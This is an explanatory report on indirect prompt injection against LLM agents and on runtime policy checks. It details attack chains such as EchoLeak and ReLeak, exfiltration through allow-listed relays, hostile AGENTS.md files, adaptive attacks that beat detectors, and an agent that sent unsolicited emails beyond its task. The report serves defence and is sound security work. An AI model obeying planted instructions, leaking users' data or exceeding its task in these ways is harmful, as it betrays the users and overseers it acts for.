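# Zero-day attacks on LLM agents and whether runtime policy enforcement can mitigate them

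## What is an LLM agent, and where does a runtime policy check sit?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop, reading data and using software tools to act for a user, for example by searching an inbox, editing a file or paying a bill. This access also makes it worth attacking. An outsider who gets text in front of the agent can sometimes change what it does. The attack is a zero-day if defenders have no signature, patch or specific rule for it when it is used. Runtime policy enforcement is one proposed remedy. Software outside the model checks each action the agent proposes against a set of rules and blocks any that break them before they take effect. Because the software checks the action rather than the text that led to it, it might stop even new attacks.

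### The agent loop

The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. It passes context to the model and executes the model's tool calls, each of which is a structured request to run one function with given arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and agents in general follow the same pattern.

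A bank request makes a good example. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a Google-led paper on policy checks for agents, use the task "refund the person who sent me money last week". With two tools, list_transactions and send_money(recipient, amount), the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's request.
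2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens, and these turn back into text.
3. The text contains either a final answer or a tool call. Here the model asks for list_transactions, since it does not yet know who sent the money.
4. The harness runs the function and appends the result, a list of payments, to the prompt.
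5. The model receives the longer prompt, finds the sender and the amount in the list, and asks for send_money with those two values. The harness executes the call and the money moves.
6. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call.

The prompt grows with every pass. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the whole of the previous one, so the bank's records stay in the same text as the user's request until the harness compresses the history to save space. The model has no direct access to the bank. It outputs text that names a function, and only the harness can run that function to make a payment.

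### Instructions hidden in data

Now suppose one of last week's payments came from a stranger, who sent a tiny sum and wrote in the payment note that refunds must go to a different account. The harness fetches the note along with the other records, so the stranger doesn't have to break into anything. The model may take the note for an instruction, and its next tool call would then be send_money with the stranger's account as the recipient. The call is well formed and uses a tool the task needs.

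Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that an attacker can leave instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository for somebody else's model to retrieve, whereas earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4 chat and their own test applications, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

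Like the model reading the note, older systems confused data with commands, and they were fixed by separating the two. Telephone exchanges once accepted control signals on the line that carried the voice, so callers could whistle commands into the phone until the network moved those signals to a separate channel (Schneier on Security, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, 2024). In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can't mistake the text for a command.

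LLMs have no such separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Prompts can carry role labels, but these only influence the prediction, and nothing in the model enforces them. Codex, for example, labels every item as system, developer, user or assistant to show how much weight it should have. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the vendor Pillar Security and a contributor to the web-security project OWASP, still called the lack of separation an unsolved architectural problem at a 2026 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

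David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This leads him to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into misusing them. In the refund case, the stranger has no authority over the user's account, but the agent does, and the stranger uses that authority through the payment note.

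### Four places for a defence

Defenders can intervene at four points: when developers train the model, when text enters the prompt, when the model proposes an action, and when the action runs.

Training aims to teach the model to rank the user's instructions above anything in the data that looks like an instruction, so that it reads the payment note but ignores it. Developers can also try to get this behavior without further training, by adding a standing instruction to the prompt to disregard commands inside retrieved documents. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) class that instruction as a best-effort heuristic, since nothing guarantees that the model will comply. Training likewise makes the model less likely to obey the note but doesn't rule it out.

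Filtering works on what the model reads. A detector can scan the list of transactions before it reaches the prompt and stop the run if the note looks like an attack. The harness can also wrap outside text in markers meant to make the model treat it as data. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the same demand.

Proposed actions are checked in case the earlier defences fail. If the note misleads the model into requesting send_money with the stranger's account, software outside the model examines that request before the harness executes it. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and they do not model why it chose a given action. The same kind of check therefore also applies when an agent goes wrong without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that met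 a "not found" result, found the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. A check on outgoing email would apply to those messages too.

Confinement limits what an action can reach once it runs. It usually takes the form of a sandbox, which restricts which files a program may write or whether it may use the network. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies; tools from other providers must enforce their own safeguards. Palumbo and colleagues find that sandboxes are typically too coarse. Blocking all external email, for example, would prevent some leaks but also a lot of ordinary work.

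A developer can use all four. David C advises putting more effort into deterministic safeguards on what the system can do and relying less on keeping hostile text away from the model, which favours checking and confinement. These two overlap in practice, but a check on tool calls has more detailed information to work with. When an agent tries to make a payment, the check has access to the amount and the destination account, while a sandbox may detect only a network connection.

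### Policies and reference monitors

A policy here is a set of rules that determines which tool calls, or sequences of tool calls, may go ahead. Policies differ in what happens when no rule applies, and the system that Palumbo and colleagues built supports two conventions. A blocking policy allows an action unless a rule identifies something wrong with it, while an authorisation policy refuses an action unless a rule permits it. If one rule permits an action and another forbids it, the action is refused.

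The simplest policy that refuses by default is an allow-list, which permits only the items on it. For the refund, the list would contain list_transactions and send_money. A hijacked agent (one that proposes whatever tool calls the attacker wants) could no longer email the user's bank statements. It could still send any amount to any account, as Tiffany and colleagues observe, and that was the main danger. Stopping the diverted refund requires rules based on the call's arguments and on what the agent has already read.

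In computer security, a checkpoint fit to enforce rules is called a reference monitor. The usual citation is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The concept is still part of US government security controls, and the one reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25* requires a monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

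All three requirements matter for agents. If the agent can edit the rules or the program that applies them, a hijacked agent will do so. Fogel described attacks in which the agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. If some tools bypass the checkpoint, the attacker will use those. Engineers may be able to verify a short rule-checking program, but not a language model with billions of parameters, which is a good reason to keep the model out of the checkpoint.

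In the loop above, the monitor sits inside step 5, between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built, attaches to the harness at three moments. It installs a policy when the user's request arrives, tests each proposed call before execution, and records the result of each call it allows for use in later tests. When it refuses a call, it sends the reason back to the model, which can then try something else. A policy on tool calls cannot constrain the agent's final message to the user, because that message involves no tool call.

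Any guarantee also depends on the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for enforcement to hold but that nobody checks at runtime. Palumbo and colleagues include the code that intercepts actions, the machinery that tracks which inputs influenced which actions, and the monitor itself. They also assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user intended. That is a large assumption, and even a monitor that works perfectly will enforce a bad policy.

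### How researchers measure a defence

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal in a test. An agent that refuses every action would score zero, so researchers also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. A defence that lowers the attack success rate can also lower utility through false positives, which are harmless texts or actions that it wrongly treats as attacks. For example, if a policy on the refund agent blocks the payment to the genuine sender, the user's task does not get done.

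Most of the systems in this field report these figures on one benchmark. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces with working tools and invented data. Each has a set of ordinary user tasks and a set of attacker goals, and a test case pairs one of each. In the banking suite, for example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill from a file while planted text tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The first version had these numbers:

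| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark places the hostile text where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated world to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's task were each completed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. They measure utility both with and without an attack. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. One defence they tested, a detector that aborts the run whenever it flags a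 tool result, raised so many false alarms that utility fell markedly.

AgentDojo is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings of user tasks and attacker goals. Tiffany and colleagues count 949 from the same 97 user tasks, so the list of attacker goals must have grown since 2024.

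An attack success rate depends on which attacks were tested. Debenedetti and colleagues tested four wordings of the same injected demands on GPT-4o, then a leading model. Three succeeded in under 6 per cent of cases and the fourth in about 58 per cent. A team that had tried only the first three would have thought the model fairly safe. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this problem when evaluating policy checks by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent completely. They then ask whether the policy would allow any sequence of tool calls that reaches the attacker's goal. The analytical defence rate is the share of goals that the policy makes unreachable. It doesn't count the model's own resistance to injection, so it doesn't depend on how the injection is worded.

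AgentDojo also has limits that a better metric would not fix. Most of its tasks finish within five turns, and in about 17 per cent of the original cases the tools that the user's task requires are enough to carry out the attack, as in the refund example. The original version also did not include an agent that keeps its context from one task to the next. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant an instruction telling such an agent to wait until the user asks for something that needs the right tools, and then carry out the attack.

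## What counts as a zero-day attack on an agent?

In ordinary software, a zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day attack uses one before a fix exists. Some writers use "zero-day" more broadly for any unpatched flaw, even one the developers know about.

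A recent flaw in Java falls between these two meanings. The security firm Calif had found a memory error in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, and the details were under embargo until a fix was ready. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the details leaked, so Calif went public on 17 November, and Oracle and OpenJDK released fixes that afternoon. An embargo implies that the vendor already knows about the flaw, so between the leak and the fix this was a zero-day only in the broader sense. Administrators then knew what to install, but their systems remained at risk until they had replaced Java everywhere they ran it, including inside every packaged copy of an application.

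### A known weakness and new attacks

Neither meaning of "zero-day" fits prompt injection well. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023, so in the narrow sense no prompt injection is a zero-day any more. But there is no complete patch, and *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on securing agents that run on supercomputers, describes the existing defences as partial. In the broad sense, every prompt injection is therefore a zero-day, even one that copies a published example word for word and could be caught by a simple filter. A useful definition has to separate such a copy from an attack that nobody has prepared for.

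Here, a zero-day attack on an agent means one for which defenders have no signature, patch or specific rule when it occurs. A signature is a stored or learned pattern that identifies a known attack. A patch changes the software to remove a flaw. A specific rule is written to stop a particular attack, for example by blocking a web address that an attacker is known to use.

An attack that the defender didn't anticipate is still a zero-day if a general rule happens to block it. Suppose a banking agent's policy allows payments only to accounts that the user has paid before. It would stop instructions in a payment note from diverting a refund to a stranger's new account, even if whoever wrote the policy had never heard of such attacks. The main question about runtime policy enforcement is whether general rules can stop unanticipated attacks reliably.

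On this definition, an attack can be a zero-day for one company but already known to another. It can also stop being a zero-day without a patch, which matters because some attacks will never be patched. Coding agents look for a file named AGENTS.md, where developers leave standing instructions. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder, where a website can place a file without asking the user. The file contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, the credentials that keep a user logged in.

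Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage and reproduced it on Codex and Claude Code. It could not establish how the file got there, but assumes a browser fetched it from a compromised site. It argues that the agents' developers have no bug to patch, because the agents followed the file as designed. Under the definition above, the attack stops being a zero-day for each company that adopts a rule against it, such as barring agents from the Downloads folder. It would remain a zero-day indefinitely under a definition that required a patch.

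### Four cases

Usage in the field is loose, and there is no agreed way to divide up zero-day attacks on agents. Surveys of prompt injection tend to sort attacks by other features. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), which covers 78 papers, classifies them by how the attacker generates the hostile text. That is useful for studying attackers but gives little idea of what the defenders were missing. The following four cases are a working division, not standard terms, and they sort attacks by what is new to the defender:

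- (a) an unknown software flaw in the harness, a tool or a library;
- (b) new wording of a known injection;
- (c) a new channel or chain of steps;
- (d) a harmful effect that the rule-writers never considered.

Software flaws (case a) are zero-days in the traditional sense, and agents have them because a harness is ordinary software. The security firm AIR found one in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). Developers can lock a plugin for these agents to a version that someone has reviewed. None of the four agents checked that the version it fetched was the reviewed one, so an attacker could substitute malicious code after the review without using text to mislead the model. AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. By mid-September Anthropic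 and OpenAI had released patches, Microsoft had not, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI without one. AIR sells protection for agent plugins, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but two vendors changed their software after its report.

Salt Labs, a research team, found an example of new wording (case b) when it tested the Gmail connection of Manus, a general-purpose agent. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes two kinds of attempt. In the first, the researchers hid an instruction in an email, and Manus identified it as malicious and told the user. In the second, they encoded a harmless test instruction in a rarely used format, and Manus decoded the text and ran it as code before giving any warning. Both attacks arrived by email, and only the form of the instruction changed. Because decoded email text could run as code on a server, the example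 also suggests a weakness in the harness and so partly fits case (a). The technique no longer works on Manus.

Check Point Research found a new channel (case c) in ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment that cannot contact other users' containers. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that all the containers could reach one internal service that supplied software packages. A container could attach notes to a package there, and containers belonging to other accounts could read them. Check Point used these notes to pass instructions to a victim's agent and to carry the victim's Gmail data back. The attacker first had to supply a prompt or shared conversation that directed the agent to the notes. The route between accounts was new, although prompt injection and email theft were already familiar. OpenAI has since closed that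 route.

The refund example can also show case (d), a harmful effect that nobody considered. Suppose the policy prevents theft by allowing the agent to return money only to the account it came from, and never more than the original amount. A stranger then plants text that leads the agent to refund every payment the user received in the past year. Each refund goes to the original sender in the correct amount, so the policy allows it, and the user ends up with an empty account. The rule-writer had planned for theft, but not for sabotage by an attacker who gains no money.

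These differences affect how well a check on the agent's actions works. If new wording leads the agent to propose a payment that the policy already forbids, the check can block it without an update. An attack through a new channel may get past the check if the rules are too narrow to cover that channel. A harm that nobody thought of probably has no rule against it, and a software flaw may let the attacker bypass the check.

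### Zero-click attacks, adaptive attacks and agents that find flaws

A zero-click attack requires no action from the victim. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* contrasts it with attacks that require someone to click a malicious link, download a file or enter a password on a fake site. An attack can be zero-click without being zero-day, and vice versa, because "zero-day" refers to how prepared the defenders are, not to what the victim does.

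SearchLeak was a zero-day vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Varonis found a way to use it to steal emails, meeting details and login codes. The Next Web reports that the attack chained three bugs and required the victim to click a link on a genuine microsoft.com address.

Attackers can also use familiar techniques that need no click from the agent's user. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, although a particular page may still contain wording that no filter recognises.

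In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack against a particular defence, often by trying variations until one gets through. A successful adaptive attack is usually also a zero-day, since the attacker has searched for something the defence does not recognise. But a zero-day need not be adaptive, because someone who knows nothing about the target's filters can get an oddly worded email past them by luck. A defence that stops a fixed set of unfamiliar attacks in a test may therefore still fail against an attacker who studies it.

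The phrase "AI zero-days" can also refer to agents that look for unknown flaws in other people's software. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) treats the security of agents and the use of agents for cybersecurity as separate subjects. The two overlap when a researcher uses one agent to find flaws in another.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented test of these definitions is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs developed in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's data, including emails, documents and Teams chats, and adding what it finds to the prompt. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim Labs' own account of the attack, which went through five stages:

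1. The attacker sends an employee an email. It contains instructions for Copilot, but they read as though they were meant for the employee, and the text never mentions AI. It gets past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal data, and all of it enters the same prompt.
3. Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information and writes it into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links, but the filter did not cover every way of writing one.
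4. The address is presented as the location of an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it without a click. A content security policy, which is an allow-list of sites that the browser may load from, blocks direct contact with the attacker's server.
5. The request goes instead to a Microsoft Teams service that is on the allow-list. This service fetches other web addresses on request, so it contacts the attacker's server and delivers the data.

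Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email also contained an instruction that kept Copilot from citing it. The employee would therefore have had little reason to suspect the email.

Anything in Copilot's context was at risk. Ravia lists the chat history, organisational data Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the company. The attacker needed no account at the company. The term "zero-click" slightly overstates how little the victim had to do, since the employee had to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, assumes a victim who at least occasionally asks Copilot to summarise emails or find information.

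According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, initial repairs followed in April, and Microsoft fixed its servers in May without customers having to do anything. The details became public on 11 June. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) notes that Aim Labs had waited until Microsoft had dealt with the problem. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to its entry in the GCVE database (2025), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

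EchoLeak exposed a zero-day vulnerability, but its only known uses were Aim Labs' own demonstrations. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the GCVE entry includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025. Reddy and Gujral also report no evidence of use outside research. They call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here means that the attack worked on a commercial product.

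Ravia presents EchoLeak as a novel chain and coins the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text leads a model to use private data without the user's consent. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, disagrees. He writes that the pattern, in which an attacker's instructions make a model put private data into a link, had already turned up in a dozen products and does not need a new term. He seems right about the pattern, but Microsoft still had no defence against this particular sequence, so under the definition above EchoLeak would have been a zero-day attack if anyone had used it in January 2025.

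The stages of EchoLeak fit the four cases better than the attack as a whole does. The email was new wording of a known injection (case b). The link filter was supposed to remove outside links but missed some, which is a software flaw (case a). The route through Teams was a new channel (case c), and without it the attack would have needed a click. If the whole attack has to be assigned to one case, (c) fits best.

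The Teams stage is the most troubling for anyone who wants to rely on rules, because the browser enforced its allow-list correctly. It contacted a permitted site, which then contacted the attacker. Willison remarks that the list was fairly broad, and a shorter one might have left out the Teams service. Still, a permitted service is safe only if it does not forward requests elsewhere, and whoever writes the list may not know that it does.

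EchoLeak also avoided tool calls in its last steps. Copilot could not send emails on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so the data left in its answer to the employee. A policy on tool calls does not cover that answer. To stop the leak at that point, the defender would have had to check the answer or what the browser did with it.

### ReLeak

In *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click ways to steal data through Copilot with an email. They used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. They notified Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, and published on 3 December, after the last patch. Cato knew of no affected customers.

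All three attacks began by getting an email past Microsoft's injection defences, so each involved new wording (case b). They differed in how the data got out:

| How the data left | Identifier | Patched in 2026 | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing fetched an image address in Copilot's answer | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | (c) new channel |
| Microsoft's background processing fetched a link in a file that Copilot had saved | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | (c), bordering on (d) |
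| Code in Copilot's sandbox contacted an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | (a) software flaw |

The sandbox attack is the simplest to classify because the software failed to enforce a sound rule. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers found ways around the block.

The Bing attack closely resembles EchoLeak, with a different Microsoft service as the relay. Bing's domain was already on the allow-list that Ravia published in 2025, and Microsoft had known for more than a year that a trusted service could forward stolen data. But Microsoft apparently had no rule to stop this through Bing until November 2026, so the attack meets the definition of a zero-day, even though Microsoft might have anticipated it. The Cato researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

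The saved-file attack falls between two cases. Microsoft already guarded against data theft, so the attack was a new channel for a known harm (case c). But it worked by saving a document to the user's own OneDrive or SharePoint storage, which a rule-writer could easily regard as keeping data inside the company (case d). The researchers made the attack work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The outgoing request came from Microsoft's background systems and could happen after the chat had ended. A runtime check on Copilot's save action would have found an ordinary document going to a permitted location. Blocking the theft would have required a rule about links inside saved files, or about what other software does with those files later.

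## Why do detectors built from known attacks miss new ones?

The email in EchoLeak got past a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to separate hostile text from harmless text. Other detectors use a list of known attacks or a description of normal activity. The information each detector has in advance determines how it handles an unfamiliar input.

### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detection

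Signature detection compares each input with stored signatures, so it catches an attack only if someone has already seen that attack, or a similar one, and recorded what identifies it. For the refund agent, one signature might be the phrase "ignore previous instructions" in a payment note. If an attacker words the same demand as a routine change of bank details, no signature matches and the note reaches the model.

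A classifier learns which features are more common in hostile training examples than in harmless ones. It then gives each new input a score between 0 and 1, which developers usually read as the probability of an attack. The system blocks any input that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. The classifier doesn't need an exact match, so a reworded version of a known attack will often still score highly. But it has no separate output for text unlike anything in its training data, so an unfamiliar attack that shares few features with the old ones can get a low score and look safe.

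Anomaly detection models normal activity and flags whatever departs from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) traces the idea to James P. Anderson, whose 1972 study introduced the reference monitor. Anderson later suggested that an intruder using a stolen account might reveal himself by working at odd hours or reading unusual amounts of data.

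This is the only one of the three methods that treats unfamiliar activity as a warning. A refund diverted to a stranger's account would stand out, but so would a refund to a friend who has just changed banks. LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* notes that the method can detect unknown attacks but may also flag legitimate activity that is new. An attack can also look normal, for example if the agent copies one extra confidential file in a week when it copies hundreds. Normal behavior is hard to define for an agent that accepts any request its user can type.

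### The cost of false alarms

A developer can usually catch more unfamiliar attacks by making a detector more sensitive, for example by lowering a classifier's threshold. This also produces more false alarms, which quickly outnumber the correct ones because most inputs are harmless.

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs. In a million inputs:

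- 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them;
- 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9 per cent.

If h is the share of inputs that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is hd / (hd + (1 − h)f). When about 1 input in 10,000 is hostile and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, better detection barely raises this share, because even a detector that caught every attack would have fewer than 1 real alarm in 100. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise the share to about 49 per cent with no change in detection.

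Axelsson made this argument about computers that produced a million log records a day, perhaps 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring a detector if a much smaller share of its alarms were real.

An agent's filter often blocks input without asking a person, so false alarms make the agent less useful. If an agent reads 50 harmless documents for each task, and each document has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 40 per cent of tasks will trigger at least one. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only illustrative, and an agent that attackers target heavily would have a higher ratio of real alarms to false ones.

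### Attacks left out of training

The most direct way to test whether a detector catches new attacks is to leave one type of attack out of its training data and test it on that type. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts a user writes to get a model past its safety rules. The classifier was nearly perfect on three of the omitted types, but its training data still included other types from the same group. Performance fell furthest on appeals to ethics, the type least like the rest. The amount of training data also varied between types, which explains part of the difference.

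In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a larger test that included indirect prompt injection. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. The detector was a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity as the model processes the text.

Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In ordinary validation, where test prompts come from the same datasets as training prompts, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of attack-harmless pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. For probes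 on three other models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

One possible reason is that the probe had learned to recognise the datasets. Six of them contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a prompt's source was often enough to classify it. A second classifier could identify the source dataset with up to 96.6 per cent accuracy. Fomin doesn't claim that this explains the whole gap, because removing the most suspect features hardly changed the results.

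Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of the training data. For harmful requests, the probe's accuracy dropped from 71.1 per cent with one dataset missing to 44.6 per cent with the whole category missing. For indirect injection, accuracy hardly changed, from 62.3 to 61.6 per cent. Training on other indirect-injection datasets had therefore given the probe almost no help with a new one, and it got nearly two in five prompts wrong either way.

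Ready-made detectors did no better on the same collection. The last column here applies the earlier calculation, again with 1 hostile input in 10,000:

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 8% | 4.2% | 0.02% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 37% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Fomin's probe | 67% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Deepset v2 | over 99.9% | 82.4% | 0.01% |

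Deepset's detector caught almost every injection because it flagged almost everything.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that detectors tend to score the attacks they miss as almost certainly harmless, rather than near the threshold, where a person might review them. Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, setting each threshold to flag about 1 per cent of the harmless prompts in one dataset. At these thresholds, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1 to 97 per cent across different kinds of attack. The average score of the missed attacks was never above 0.01.

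A standard check of whether a detector's scores match real frequencies can hide this problem. One Prompt Guard model had an average error of 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The overall error can stay low because, as Biswas shows, m confidently missed attacks among N inputs add at most m/N to it. If 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, missing every attack would raise the overall error by at most 0.0001.

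Biswas traced the misses to what the detectors had learned to look for. In a controlled comparison, they responded much more to content that sounded harmful than to the presence of an instruction that didn't belong in the document. An instruction to translate the output or change its format, for example, contains nothing harmful in itself. All three detectors missed such injections, as did a language model that Biswas used as a judge. Biswas did not retrain the detectors, so some of these attacks may have resembled their training data. The result shows how badly a threshold can transfer from one kind of attack to another, which is slightly different from showing that detectors miss completely new attacks.

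### Attackers who try again

Fomin points out that these tests use fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. A real attacker can often try again after a failure.

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. For n attempts that each succeed with probability p, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and 300 attempts would raise the probability to about 95 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. Sending identical text to a fixed filter produces the same result every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure may improve the odds.

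*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks that adapt to the defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The automated attacks repeatedly revised a text based on how the defence responded to it. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. The adaptive attacks succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

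Four of the defences were detectors placed around the model. An automated search beat ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor in more than 90 per cent of cases, and a fourth, PIGuard, in 71 per cent. The search received each detector's score after every attempt. An outsider attacking a company's system might not get these scores, but anyone can download ProtectAI's detector or Prompt Guard and refine attacks against it in private. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a stricter detector could have caught them only by also flagging more ordinary text.

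MELON, a detector that doesn't learn from past attacks, also failed. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent proposes one of the same tool calls again, MELON attributes that call to planted text. The search succeeded against MELON in 76 per cent of cases without knowledge of how it works, and in 95 per cent with full knowledge.

Training the agent's model to resist injections has a similar weakness if the training relies on a fixed set of attacks. AgentDojo's standard attacks reportedly succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained in this way. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96 per cent. They used a great deal of computing power and tested each defence on a benchmark suited to it, so the percentages show that the defences can fail but cannot be used to rank them.

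*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, not counting duplicates. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final message to the user. About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

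Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants did not run out of attacks that worked. But the successes were concentrated in some scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 30. The simple formula therefore overstates how exposed some tasks were and understates it for others.

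The competition also gave attackers unusual advantages. They could read the conversation before writing the injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on the success rate of attacks that get one turn with the agent, so the figures don't estimate how often real attacks succeed.

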